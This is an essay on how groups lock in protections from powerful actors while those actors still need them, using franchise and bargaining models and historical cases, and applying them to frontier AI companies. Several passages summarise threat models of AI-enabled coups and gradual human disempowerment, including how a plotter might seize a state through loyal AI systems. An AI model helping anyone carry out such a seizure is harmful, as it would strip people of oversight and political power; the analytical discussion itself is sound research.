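# Securing binding constraints on powerful actors while they still need human cooperation

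## The problem: protections that rest on being needed

A ruler who fights with infantry needs large numbers of ordinary men, who can ask for something in return for serving, such as a vote or a say over taxes. The ruler agrees because refusing would mean losing battles. A generation later, the ruler buys weapons that a few specialists can operate. The men still legally have their rights, but the ruler could now revoke those rights without losing a war.

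Political scientists and economists have studied which protections survive a change like that, and what a group can do to secure them while the ruler still needs it, mostly by looking at armies, voting rights and labour. The same questions now apply to artificial intelligence (AI). The companies that build AI depend on human researchers and public consent, and they are building systems that could do the researchers' work. People who want to limit those companies, or governments that use their systems, may have more power to do so now than they will later.

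Elites have historically granted rights in exchange for soldiers, as John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth describe in *Forged Through Fire*. The heavy cavalry of the Middle Ages needed few peasants, so aristocrats kept power to themselves. Gunpowder weapons needed large infantries, and elites had to concede some rights to raise them (outlined in NYU Law's *A Fighting Chance for Democracy*). Ferejohn and Rosenbluth write that governments desperate for manpower "may be forced to pay more attention to the common man" (quoted in the Claremont Review of Books). Ferejohn worries that this process is now reversing, since professional armies and automated warfare make ordinary people less important to defence. He and Rosenbluth also ask what becomes of democracy once the forces behind it have gone (excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Forged Through Fire*, 2017).

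Statistical evidence supports the claim that technology changes how many people a state needs. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century and that precision weapons made them less desirable in the late twentieth. They examined the size of armies but not what soldiers got in return, so the study doesn't show whether states treat people worse when they need fewer of them.

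### Leverage, promises and binding constraints

The infantrymen in the opening example are a *cooperating group*, meaning people whose work, loyalty, money or consent a powerful party needs at a given time. The *powerful party* is the ruler, state or company that they ask to accept limits on its actions. Their *leverage* is how much worse off they can make the powerful party by withholding cooperation.

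Leverage can win a protection without being able to keep it. Suppose the powerful party would gain *g* by dropping the protection. The group can respond by refusing to cooperate, at a cost *L* to the powerful party, and others (a court, a rival party, a foreign government) can impose a further cost *E*. A party that looks only to its own advantage keeps the protection as long as

*L* + *E* > *g*.

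When a machine takes over the group's work, *L* falls towards zero. The protection then lasts only if *E* alone is larger than *g*.

Both sides can foresee this, which creates a *commitment problem*. Nobody believes a promise if the party making it will later have both the motive and the power to break it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), explaining the research behind that year's economics prize, gave this problem as the reason institutions that hold a society back often persist.

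A *binding constraint* is a limit that a powerful party cannot drop at will, as it could a mere promise, because someone else can enforce the limit or because dropping it would leave the party worse off than keeping it. Some binding constraints have no outside enforcer. These are *self-enforcing arrangements*, which each party keeps out of its own interest, and a new technology threatens them most directly. An arrangement that depends on *L* can hold for fifty years and then lapse even though no one has changed its terms.

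*Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2005) distinguishes two kinds of power. *De jure power* comes from formal rules, such as those that grant votes, seats and vetoes. *De facto power* comes from force, money, organisation or being indispensable, regardless of those rules. A soldier has de jure power through the vote and de facto power through the option of not turning up to fight. A group that expects to lose its de facto power has a reason to turn it into de jure power while it can.

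That conversion can fail. In the model in Acemoglu and Robinson's *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008), a change in the formal rules gives elites a reason to invest more in de facto power, and this investment partly or even fully offsets the change. A democracy may survive and still choose economic institutions that favour the elite.

How a group writes a rule also affects how well the rule protects it once it is no longer needed. *Entrenchment* makes a rule harder to change than ordinary rules, for example by requiring a supermajority, so a party that no longer needs the group still has to win over other people. A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a fixed date, so the group must bargain for renewal with whatever leverage it has left by then.

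### How the question reached AI

Three works published between January and April 2025 applied this reasoning to AI. They differ on what people stand to lose, and each has a different weak point.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful actors look after ordinary people because people yield a return, through taxes or profits, and because they affect who stays in power, through votes or credible threats. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work gains when it builds schools, runs honest courts and protects the flow of information. A company that needs scarce engineers pays them well and offers perks such as laundry service. If AI could do the work more cheaply, states would draw their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use AI, companies would earn theirs from AI systems, and spending on people would bring no financial return. Drago and Laine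 call this loss of incentive the *intelligence curse*, after the "resource curse" of states that live on oil or minerals and neglect their citizens.

They suggest watching where states get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average revenue of states in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If ordinary countries come to rely on AI for revenue as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil, the curse is taking hold.

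The weakest premise is the inference from a state's source of income to how it treats its people. Drago and Laine concede that an incentive is not a certainty, and oil states have treated their people very differently. Oman built public services, while Equatorial Guinea, with similar resource income per head, left most people in misery. Norway did best, and it had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil, which favours setting up institutions early. But Norway is only a partial test, because it still needed its people as officials, soldiers and workers. Drago and Laine expect AI to create a stronger incentive than oil because oil runs out and takes people to manage, whereas AI keeps improving and could replace people in the economy, the army and the bureaucracy. They also doubt that the threat of revolt could replace economic value as a protection, because a regime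 that buys off its people under threat can always go back to repression.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader case, which covers culture as well as the economy and the state. It argues that large social systems serve human wants fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will. People keep these systems in line openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. If AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. Trouble in one system then spreads to others, as when a company turns economic power into political influence. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, which the paper calls *gradual disempowerment*,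 and this can happen without any human or AI plotting it.

The state is their clearest example. It needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and even basic functions such as collecting taxes rely on most people complying without coercion. A government that abuses its security forces, or the population they come from, risks being overthrown. Individual officers can also refuse orders.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the systems to check one another moves the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI profits and shared them out, for example, citizens who once funded the state would live on its payments, giving it leverage over them. In the inequality above, *E* is in danger as well as *L*, because courts, legislatures and regulators are also strong partly because the state needs its people.

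The premise most open to doubt is that formal influence declines along with usefulness. Retired people do little paid work, yet in most democracies they keep their votes and pensions. One can reply that they live in a society that still needs nearly everyone else, and that no country has tested what happens when its whole population stops being needed. But the lack of such a test also leaves the premise unproven. The paper says of implicit influence that "we have never seen its absence", and describes disempowerment as hard to measure because there is no outside reference point. Its proposed measures include AI's share of national output and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems.

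*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a more practical test, which is whether people can still take back a delegated function, whatever their formal right to do so. An organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off but be unable to function without it, because nobody remembers how to do the work. The paper does not treat this as inevitable, since fallback systems, retained human expertise and rehearsed transitions all make an interruption less disruptive.

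*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the AI strategy research institute Forethought, examines the most extreme case, the seizure of a state. The report points out that even dictators need soldiers to use the weapons, civil servants to carry out orders and a workforce to keep the economy going, and any of these people may refuse. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace them all with systems loyal to one person, who would then not have to win anyone over before a coup or fear a strike after it.

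In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a case from Ghana where officers took power, but discontent spread so widely that they ended up handing over to a more democratic government. The country could not function well without the cooperation of the discontented, but it might have if machines could have replaced them. On the account Davidson finds most convincing, military coups succeed when soldiers come to expect that they will, so a plotter might need to control only a tenth of the military's AI systems if the other nine tenths defaulted to doing nothing in a crisis.

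Forethought says that all this assumes AI far more capable than that of April 2025, including robots that can fully replace soldiers. The political premise looks weaker than the technical one. An army would have to adopt such machines under a command structure that puts one person's orders above the law, and generals, legislators and courts would have time to object. Forethought replies that a war scare could rush the decision, and that a head of state who is already commander-in-chief has a respectable-sounding reason to demand obedience. That is possible, but so far hypothetical. Davidson calls a coup by an AI company even more speculative because it lacks close precedents.

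### Whose cooperation, and who would be bound

A *frontier AI company*, one that trains the most capable AI models, needs both skilled staff and public consent. These needs give people quite different kinds of leverage.

Staff can resign, join a competitor, refuse a project or warn outsiders about it. They are few and can act within days. Their leverage is also the most vulnerable, because it would shrink with *automated AI research* (AI systems doing the research and engineering behind the next AI systems). Many researchers now need access to a company's strongest models to do their jobs. Forethought warns that once AI can develop AI, that access might narrow to a handful of senior leaders.

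AI companies depend on public consent. Customers can stop paying, voters can elect people willing to regulate, investors can withhold capital, and communities that host data centres can fight the permits. Millions of people share this leverage and find it hard to use together. But it would not necessarily disappear once AI can do research, because a company without engineers would still need revenue, land and electricity. Drago and Laine expect customers' leverage to weaken later, as people without wages buy less and companies trade more with one another.

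The constraints would mainly bind companies and their executives. Forethought adds heads of state and military officials, because it considers them, along with the leaders of AI projects, the most likely to attempt a coup. A company can limit itself through a *safety framework*, its published policy on which AI capabilities require which safeguards and when it will slow or stop. Legislators can pass oversight laws. States can also conclude a *compute agreement*, a rule or treaty that limits or monitors the chips and data centres that train and run AI. Forethought observes that laws are hard to establish and hard to remove, while company policies are easier to adopt and to drop. An enforced law is therefore closer to a binding constraint than a safety framework that nobody enforces, which is close to a promise.

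### What each kind of evidence can show

No society has yet gone through the whole sequence with AI, so the evidence comes from other settings or from partway through the sequence. Formal models can show that a promise must fail, or can hold, under stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions are true. Case histories show who had leverage, when they lost it, and what happened to the protection. However, the outcome in any single case has several causes, and authors who cover a wide range of cases depend on other scholars' work. Ferejohn, for example, told NYU Law that he and Rosenbluth, as political scientists, had to build on secondary sources.

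Labour contracts make a cleaner comparison because they have a signed text and a date, and the machine arrives afterwards. But courts usually enforce contracts, so *E* stays high while *L* falls, and citizens facing their own government may have no such enforcement. Statistics across many countries can test whether a pattern holds beyond a few chosen cases, but averages may hide interesting differences between countries. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, considers the variation among resource-rich countries more interesting than their lower average growth, and Daw (2025), in *Natural resources and development*, describes the econometric work on the subject as lacking consensus.

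The conduct of AI companies is the most direct evidence, but the record is short and covers only companies that still needed their staff and the public. If a company dropped a commitment even under those conditions, that is a strong reason not to rely on similar commitments later. Keeping a commitment is much weaker evidence of what a company would do once it needed nobody's help. Legal texts specify who has a duty, who may enforce it and how many votes it would take to repeal it. Whether a regulator will use its powers against a rich company depends on budgets, expertise and political support, which are hard to judge from the text of a law.

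## Formal models of promises made under temporary pressure

A rich elite has reason to deny poor people the vote, because they can use it to tax the rich. Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), attribute the extension of the vote in nineteenth-century Europe to elites' fear of revolution. Elites could have offered the poor payments and kept control of government, but the poor had good reason to expect the payments to stop once the danger passed. The vote would let them set taxes themselves in later years.

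### How the franchise model works

The model has two players: a poor majority and a rich elite that controls the government at the start. Acemoglu and Robinson justify treating each group as a single player by assuming that rebels can deny a share of the spoils to anyone who doesn't take part, so nobody gains by leaving the risk to others.

1. Both sides learn whether the poor could revolt in this period. They can with probability *q*, whatever happened in the period before.
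2. The elite decides whether to extend the vote. If it doesn't, it sets the tax rate. The government divides tax revenue equally among everyone, so a higher rate moves money from rich to poor.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote and do not revolt, they set the tax rate.
4. People put their capital to work and earn their income.

In the model, a revolt always succeeds. It destroys part of the economy's capital and leaves the elite with nothing, so the elite will pay a great deal to avoid one. But in a quiet period the elite has no reason to pay, so it sets the tax rate at zero.

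Suppose that in a hypothetical country 80 per cent of people are poor (*λ* = 0.8), and that each poor person owns 1 unit of capital (*h*) and each rich person 11, for an average of 3 (*H*). A unit of capital earns 1 per period in the market (*A*) or 0.7 in home production (*B*), which the government cannot tax. The tax rate never goes above 30 per cent, because at any higher rate people would move their capital into home production. A revolt leaves 40 per cent of capital intact (*μ* = 0.4). Everyone values income one period away at 90 per cent of the same income today (*β* = 0.9).

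The table gives the value today of all present and future income under four outcomes.

| Outcome | Formula for a poor person | Poor person | Rich person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes, ever | *Ah* / (1 − *β*) | 10 | 110 |
| Full tax for one period, then none | *Ah* / (1 − *β*) + (*A* − *B*)(*H* − *h*) | 10.6 | 107.6 |
| Revolt | *μAH* / [*λ*(1 − *β*)] | 15 | 0 |
| A vote that nobody can withdraw | [*Bh* + (*A* − *B*)*H*] / (1 − *β*) | 16 | 86 |

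One round of concessions is worth far less to the poor than a revolt. The elite can do better than that if the threat is likely to return, because it will then have to pay again. If it taxes at the full 30 per cent whenever the poor could revolt, and only then, a poor person facing that choice can expect

16 − 5.4(1 − *q*).

This equals 15, the value of revolt, when *q* is about 0.81, a threshold Acemoglu and Robinson call *q\**. Temporary concessions are enough to prevent a revolt when *q* is above this threshold, but the elite has to extend the vote when it is below.

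A majority that can threaten revolt in nine periods out of ten gets concessions but never the vote. A majority that can do so in only one period out of ten would value the same concessions at 11.1, less than the 15 it could get from revolt, so the elite must give it the vote instead. Once a threat arises, the better-organised majority does slightly worse, because the elite sets its concessions just high enough to match the 15 from revolt, while the vote is worth 16, though the other majority may have to wait a long time for its chance. A group that expects to lose its leverage should therefore ask for control, because it will not be able to enforce a promise of payments later.

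The threshold depends on how well the poor can punish the elite's past behaviour. In the main version of the model, each side responds only to present circumstances. If the poor can also punish the elite at the next opportunity for cutting taxes in a quiet period, the elite has a reason to keep paying in quiet periods. Acemoglu and Robinson prove that concessions then suffice at lower values of *q*. With the numbers above, the threshold is about 0.44.

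### How well the model fits the history

In Britain the timing fits fairly well. Earl Grey, introducing the reform bill of 1831, said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". In the 1850s the House of Commons mostly opposed further reform because it saw no need. After an economic downturn and the Hyde Park riots of 1866, the Reform Act of 1867 raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

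Acemoglu and Robinson also use the model to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, got a welfare state, while Britain and France, which had weaker labour movements, extended the vote. The contrast is less clear than this suggests, because all German men over 25 could vote after 1870. But parliament could not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled voting in the countryside, so the elite kept control of the government. This is still consistent with the model, in which the vote matters only because it brings control over taxes.

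Langtry (2024), in *Why do elites extend property rights*, describes a line of work that explains the reforms differently, in which one faction of an elite brings in new voters because it benefits from having them. If that is right, an excluded group needs allies inside the elite more than it needs a credible threat. The British politician Benjamin Disraeli, who carried the 1867 act, may have hoped that the new voters would support his Conservatives. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that the party lost the next election, and that the act enlarged the electorate by 145 per cent in the boroughs but only 45 per cent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strong. They concede that the defeat does not prove what Disraeli intended, and that British women got the vote mostly because of changing social values rather than fear of revolt.

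A more serious limitation here is that the elite in this model cannot fight back. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that Acemoglu and Robinson added repression in a 2006 book, as a third option beside making concessions and extending the vote. An elite that can easily repress opposition has less reason to do either. The Academy judges that several of the theory's core claims fit the data well, though the support is not unequivocal.

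### What happens if the vote can be withdrawn

The model assumes that the elite can never take back the vote once it has extended it. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that excluding people again becomes harder after political parties have formed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences adds that unions and other organisations grow up around democracy and will fight to keep it, and that the public has more control over the army than before. It points out that all 27 countries that counted as democracies in 1920 were democracies in 2020. But comparing only those two dates misses any country that lost democracy in between and regained it, as Germany did. Earlier, France had taken the vote from 2.8 million men in 1850, only two years after introducing universal male suffrage, and had a coup in 1851.

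All these defences rely on voters keeping some de facto power, through their organisations or through soldiers who will not act against them. A group that machines have made dispensable might lack that power.

A short calculation, which is an extension of the example and not part of Acemoglu and Robinson's paper, shows how much the assumption matters. Keep the numbers above, but suppose that the threat of revolt never returns, and that the elite withdraws the vote with probability *r* in each later period. The vote is then worth

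10 + 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.9*r*)

to a poor person. If *r* is zero, this gives 16, as before. It drops below 15, the value of revolt, once *r* exceeds about 2.2 per cent. At that rate the vote would last 45 periods on average, and the poor would still do no worse by revolting now. If the elite is certain to withdraw the vote after one period, it is worth 10.6, the same as one round of concessions.

The 2.2 per cent figure depends heavily on how attractive revolt is, so it is not a general rule. If a revolt left 30 per cent of capital intact instead of 40, it would be worth only 11.25 to a poor person, who would then accept a vote even with a 42 per cent chance of its being withdrawn each period. A group with a better alternative today needs a more secure promise before it will give that alternative up.

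*Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) gives a rough idea of real failure rates. It reports an estimated half-life of sixteen years for democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005. If the risk is constant, that is a failure rate of about 4.2 per cent a year. If each period in the original example lasts one year, the poor would revolt rather than accept a vote with that risk of being lost. The comparison is loose, since a country can replace its constitution without taking away anyone's vote, and some constitutions are much safer than the average.

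When *r* is too high, neither concessions nor the vote can prevent a revolt that leaves the elite with nothing, so the elite too would gain from being able to bind itself. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences makes a related point with a simplified one-period model. If the two sides could make an enforceable bargain over taxes and payments, both would be better off, and the elite would never need to give up control. A powerful party that wants a group's cooperation badly enough may therefore help to make its own promise binding.

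The elite is also more likely to withdraw the vote when democracy costs it more in taxes. In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) drop the assumption that democracy is permanent and let the elite stage a coup, from which it has less to lose during a recession. The poor would like to prevent a coup by promising low taxes, but the elite may not believe them, so both sides now have a commitment problem. Coups are more likely in unequal societies, where poor voters want higher taxes. Such a society may alternate between democracy and elite rule, as Argentina did when it lost democracy in 1930, 1955 and 1976 and regained it each time.

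Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that redistributing land or education could make democracy safer, because voters would later demand less from the rich. But they add that the elite may see the reform coming and stage a coup before it is complete, and give Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973 as examples. Slow transfers of power carry a similar risk, since the powerful party can act while the weaker one is only partly protected.

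### A minority that expects to be weaker later

In the franchise model the poor are a majority, so the vote gives them control. James Fearon's 1998 work on ethnic conflict, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences groups with such models, deals with a minority for whom the vote is not enough. The minority finds itself in a new state that the majority will control. At first the state is weak, with little army or police force, and the minority has a reasonable chance of breaking away. Later the state will be stronger. The Krajina Serbs were in this position when Croatia moved towards leaving Yugoslavia in 1990.

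The minority can fight now or accept the new state and see how the majority treats it. Suppose the disputed land is worth 1 to each side, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. The minority would win a war today with probability 0.5 and a war in a few years with probability 0.2. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.4 to the minority. If it waits, a war will be worth only 0.1 to it, so the majority will need to offer only 0.1 to keep the peace. The minority therefore fights now. Both sides would have preferred a lasting settlement that split the land equally, since each would get 0.5 instead of 0.4, but nobody can hold the majority to it once the state is strong.

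Neither side in this account has to hate the other or misjudge its strength. Powell (2006) showed that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, lies behind the different kinds of commitment problem that Fearon had described, including preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before it gets weaker. If the minority were losing power slowly, the majority could compensate it for each small loss as it happened, but a sudden loss may be larger than anything the majority can compensate for in advance.

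Acemoglu and Robinson note that extending the franchise to only some of the poor has no value as a commitment unless it gives the poor a majority. Two employee seats on a nine-member company board would have the same weakness if the board decides by simple majority. A group too small to win a vote needs another safeguard, such as a veto or control over its own region. In *Containing Fear*, Lake and Rothchild see collective fear of the future as the most common source of ethnic conflict, and they include power-sharing among the arrangements that can reassure a minority. But power-sharing may fail once power shifts, because a majority strong enough to break its promises may be able to ignore a veto too.

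### Keeping the vote while losing control

An elite may find it easier to regain control in other ways than to change a formal rule, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's 2008 model of persistent elites.

In that model, an elite and a larger body of citizens compete for power in every period. The winner chooses the economic rules for that period, such as whether employers have to compete for workers, and the political system for the next. The elite gets its power by spending on bribery, armed groups or the capture of political parties, for example. Citizens can spend too, and they sometimes manage to organise, though nobody can predict when. Democracy gives citizens a fixed additional advantage.

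The elite has more reason to spend on politics because it is small. Suppose there are 10 landowners and 1,000 workers, and each worker produces 1 unit. If landowners compete for labour, workers keep everything they produce. If landowners can instead hold down wages, suppose that this wastes a tenth of output and that workers receive 60 per cent of the rest. Each worker then loses 0.46, while each landowner gains 36, or 78 times as much. A landowner can therefore justify a much larger contribution to a shared political fund than a worker, who can hardly justify any.

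Now suppose the country becomes democratic, which gives citizens a new advantage. Under certain conditions, the elite raises its spending by exactly enough to cancel that advantage. Each landowner spends until another unit of money would no longer raise the chance of winning by enough to be worth spending. Democracy raises that level of spending by the size of the citizens' advantage, so the chance of getting rules that favour the elite is the same as under dictatorship. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result *invariance*.

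The invariance result holds only if money buys as much power in a democracy as in a dictatorship. When Acemoglu and Robinson limit how the elite can use its money under democracy, the result no longer holds, and a country's political system today affects which system it is likely to have tomorrow. Laws against bribery or private militias would be such limits, and they may help citizens as much as the vote does.

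Making a formal rule harder to change can also help the elite. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, if political systems are harder to change than economic rules, the result can be *captured democracy*, in which elections continue but the elite still gets the economic rules it wants. Rules that favour the elite may even be more likely than under dictatorship. Their historical example is the American South after the Civil War, where planters maintained a low-wage plantation economy even though slavery had ended and former slaves had gained the vote.

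A modest increase in the citizens' democratic advantage may encourage the elite to spend more on countering it, because the elite has more to lose if democracy lasts. Once democratic institutions are strong enough, however, democracy can become permanent. The model can't be used to determine how strong they must be in any actual country. It suggests that a group bargaining for a formal right should consider which decisions the right covers and how else the powerful party could influence them.

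### Cooperation that uses up leverage

In the *obsolescing bargain*, which the economist Raymond Vernon described in 1971, the group gives up its leverage by cooperating. In the models discussed so far, it loses leverage because of outside events, such as a revolutionary moment passing or a new state growing stronger. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, call the obsolescing bargain the best-known model of how multinational companies and host governments deal with each other.

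Before a mining company invests, it can take its money elsewhere, so a country that wants a mine has to offer good terms. After the company has dug the mine, it cannot take the shafts away, and Eden and colleagues describe its assets as turning into hostages. The government can then raise taxes or royalties, or take the mine over, and the company will often keep operating because it would otherwise lose everything it has spent.

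A mining company that invests abroad may be one of the richest companies in the world, with excellent lawyers, and still be the weaker party once it has built the mine, so wealth and foresight are not enough to protect it. Schnitzer (1996), in *Expropriation and Control Rights*, finds that investors may invest too little if their bargaining position is too weak, because they expect "creeping expropriation" once the money is spent. The host country then loses investment it wanted. Researchers who build an AI system that can do their own jobs are in much the same position as the mining company, except that they are less able to tell when their work will no longer be needed.

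Thomas and Worrall, in *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation*, point out that a host government may gain from seizing an investment today but also has a long-term interest in good relations, so it does not always take advantage of investors. A company that invests in stages always has another stage to withhold. The arrangement is self-enforcing as long as the next stage is worth more to the government than what it could seize now.

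Cooperation in stages breaks down if both sides know which stage is the last. The government will have no reason to behave well after the final investment, so the company will not make it. The stage before then becomes the last one, and the same reasoning rules out each earlier investment, back to the first. If neither side knows which stage is the last, cooperation can continue, although it gets weaker as the end seems more likely.

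Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, contrasted manufacturing with mining and other natural resource industries. He found that where technology keeps changing and companies are integrated across borders, a company's bargain with the host government weakens very slowly, and the company's power may even grow. A government that seizes a factory does not get the newer machines that come later.

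### Ways to make a promise hold

A protection lasts while the cost the group can impose for breaking it, *L*, plus the cost others can impose, *E*, exceeds the gain from breaking it, *g*. If *L* is about to disappear, the group has to find a new source of *L*, raise *E*, reduce *g*, or try to take the decision away from the powerful party. Each of these still requires someone, though not always the group, to have power when the powerful party would otherwise break the protection.

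Extending the franchise is the standard example of transferring control instead of promising benefits. Schnitzer's investors similarly use their control rights in a project to protect themselves after they have put their money in. Such a transfer saves the group from having to bargain again every year, but it has no effect if the soldiers, officials or engineers who must carry out the group's decisions obey the old ruler instead. Alberts and colleagues conclude that democracy lasts when each side can penalize the other for breaking the bargain. Many of the successful transitions they discuss protected the old elite with vetoes, upper chambers or extra seats. The same devices could protect a group that is about to become weaker, if it keeps enough power to penalize those who ignore them.

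Creating new leverage requires the group to keep some power. Kobrin's manufacturers do this by continuing to invent things that the host country wants. Workers could similarly move into tasks that the new machines cannot do, or keep control of something the machines depend on. This can preserve their leverage for a good while, but it fails if machines eventually become able to do the new tasks too. A group that relies on this approach should therefore try to convert each new source of leverage into something more durable.

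A group with an outside enforcer does not need leverage of its own. Investors have developed this approach furthest. Nearly 2,700 international agreements protect foreign investment against the policies of host countries (Horn and Tangerås 2021, *Economics of International Investment Agreements*), and many let a company bring a claim against a government outside that country's courts. The enforcer must be beyond the powerful party's control and have its own reasons to act. States have such reasons when it comes to investment, because they want their own companies protected abroad. It is harder to find a government with an equal interest in how another country treats its workers or voters.

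Outside enforcement can also be too rigid. Horn and Tangerås study "carve-outs", which excuse a government from compensating investors for some harmful regulations, and find conditions under which these prevent both too little investment and too much regulation. A rule meant to last for decades may survive longer if it states in advance when exceptions apply, because circumstances will arise that nobody foresaw.

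The powerful party can post something valuable as security, which it loses if it breaks the promise. In the franchise example, withdrawing the vote would be worth 24 to each rich person (110 minus 86), so a coup would be worthwhile even if it wiped out a whole period's income of 11. To deter it, the security would have to exceed 24 for each rich person, which is more than two periods' income.

The group needs no remaining power of its own if a third party beyond the powerful party's reach holds the security and can judge whether the powerful party has broken its promise. In the obsolescing bargain, the wrong side holds the security, since the host country that made the promise also has the company's mine.

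Another approach is to give other people a stake in the promise. The parties and unions that grow up around the vote will defend it for their own sake, and a promise that lenders or trading partners have come to rely on is harder to break. This works only if those allies have power when it is needed. If the machines that replace the group also make its allies dispensable, both lose their leverage at the same time. The best allies are people whose power has a different source, such as landowners or foreign suppliers.

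It may also be possible to change what the powerful party wants. In Langtry's model, an elite can either take other people's output or use it to provide public goods, such as roads or a legal code. A small elite is tempted to take, because each member gets a large share. If the elite admits enough new people and gives them secure property rights, each share becomes so small that members prefer the public good, which they can all enjoy without dividing it. If each unit of resources produces a public good worth 0.01 to every person, this preference changes when the elite reaches 100 members. Langtry sees a possible example in China's reforms after 1978, which extended property rights but not voting rights.

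The elite in this model never binds itself, so it has no promise to break. But Langtry assumes that nobody can take property rights back, and that every new member has enough power to claim a share of whatever the elite takes. The elite admits new people only because everyone left outside will then work and invest more. It is less willing to admit them when more of the country's wealth comes from things that nobody had to work for, such as raw materials. Goods that machines produced without the group's labour would have the same effect.

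## Case histories: political protections that were removed

Native nations in the United States, the Cossacks of Ukraine, India's princes, white Zimbabweans and the people of Hong Kong all won protections from a government that needed something from them, and all later lost much of what they had won. In the models, protections fail because the protected group loses its leverage. These five histories can be used to check that explanation against what governments did and the reasons they gave.

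This section covers only protections that failed, so it cannot show how often protections fail. Some of these groups were privileged, and losing a protection was not always an injustice. India's princes drew tax-free public incomes by right of birth. White farmers in Zimbabwe held land that colonial governments had taken from Africans, and Cossack officers lived partly off the labour of peasants.

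| Group | Protection agreed | Need largely over | Protection removed | Years between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native nations east of the Mississippi | from 1778 | 1815 | from 1830 | 15 |
| Cossack state in Ukraine | 1654 | 1709 | 1764 | 55 |
| Cossacks of the lower Dnieper | 1654 | 1774 | 1775 | 1 |
| India's princes | 1947–50 | 1950 | 1971 | 21 |
| White Zimbabweans (seats) | 1979 | 1980 | 1987 | 7 |
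| White Zimbabweans (land) | 1979 | military need 1980, economic need never | 2000 | 20 or none |
| Hong Kong | 1984 | gradually after 1997 | 2020 | up to 23 |

The dates for the end of a need are rough, since few needs end in a single year.

### Native nations and the United States

In 1778, while the United States was at war with Britain, the Delaware nation lived between the American base at Fort Pitt, now Pittsburgh, and the British post at Detroit. According to DocsTeach's *Treaty with the Delawares*, the Delaware used this position to force concessions. In the *Articles of Agreement and Confederation* (1778), which Andrew and Thomas Lewis signed for the United States, the Delaware agreed to let American troops through, sell them food and horses, and send warriors. The Americans promised a fort to protect Delaware families and guaranteed the nation's territory for as long as it kept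 the alliance. The agreement also allowed for a new state, led by the Delaware and with a representative in Congress, if Congress approved.

DocsTeach reports that Congress never ratified the treaty and that the United States kept none of its promises. White Eyes, the chief who had led the negotiations, died within months. DocsTeach says he was murdered, while the Heinz History Center gives the official cause as smallpox and mentions rumours of a killing. The Delaware had given their help without a ratified treaty. Lost leverage does not explain this first failure, because the war with Britain would continue for years.

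Other nations had a more durable source of leverage. The National Park Service's *Erosion of the Middle Ground* describes how the peoples of the Great Lakes played European empires off against one another for nearly two centuries. When France left in 1763, Britain stopped accommodating them, but an uprising led by the Ottawa chief Pontiac persuaded the British to start again. After the War of 1812 ended in 1815, the Great Lakes peoples no longer had a rival empire to turn to, although British influence took almost another decade to fade. Kiel writes in *Re-drawing the Line* that the Americans by then "saw little need for military alliance" with Native peoples, and that the fur trade, which relied on Native suppliers, was giving way to grain and raw materials.

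Past loyalty earned the Choctaw little. American Battlefield Trust's *No Good Feelings* recounts that Choctaw warriors fought for General Andrew Jackson at New Orleans in 1815. In 1830, when Jackson was president, the Choctaw signed a treaty that moved them west of the Mississippi.

The best statistical evidence on timing comes from *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential* (Spirling, 2014), which scores about 600 treaties and agreements made between 1784 and 1911 by how harsh their wording is. The terms became harsher in the 1820s. They changed little after 1871, when the House of Representatives gained a say in such agreements, so relative power seems to have mattered more than who did the negotiating. But rapid settlement and cotton planting in the 1820s also made Native land more valuable to the United States. In the earlier inequality, *g* was rising while *L*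 fell, and the wording of the treaties cannot show which change mattered more.

The Creek Nation still had one thing the government wanted, its land in Georgia and Alabama. In 1832 it gave up all its land east of the Mississippi in return for land in the west that the United States "solemnly guarantied". The United States later gave it a formal title deed and, in 1856, promised that no state would ever include its land. Most of that western land is now in the state of Oklahoma. The exchange was an obsolescing bargain like the mining company's, because the Creek could give up the eastern land only once.

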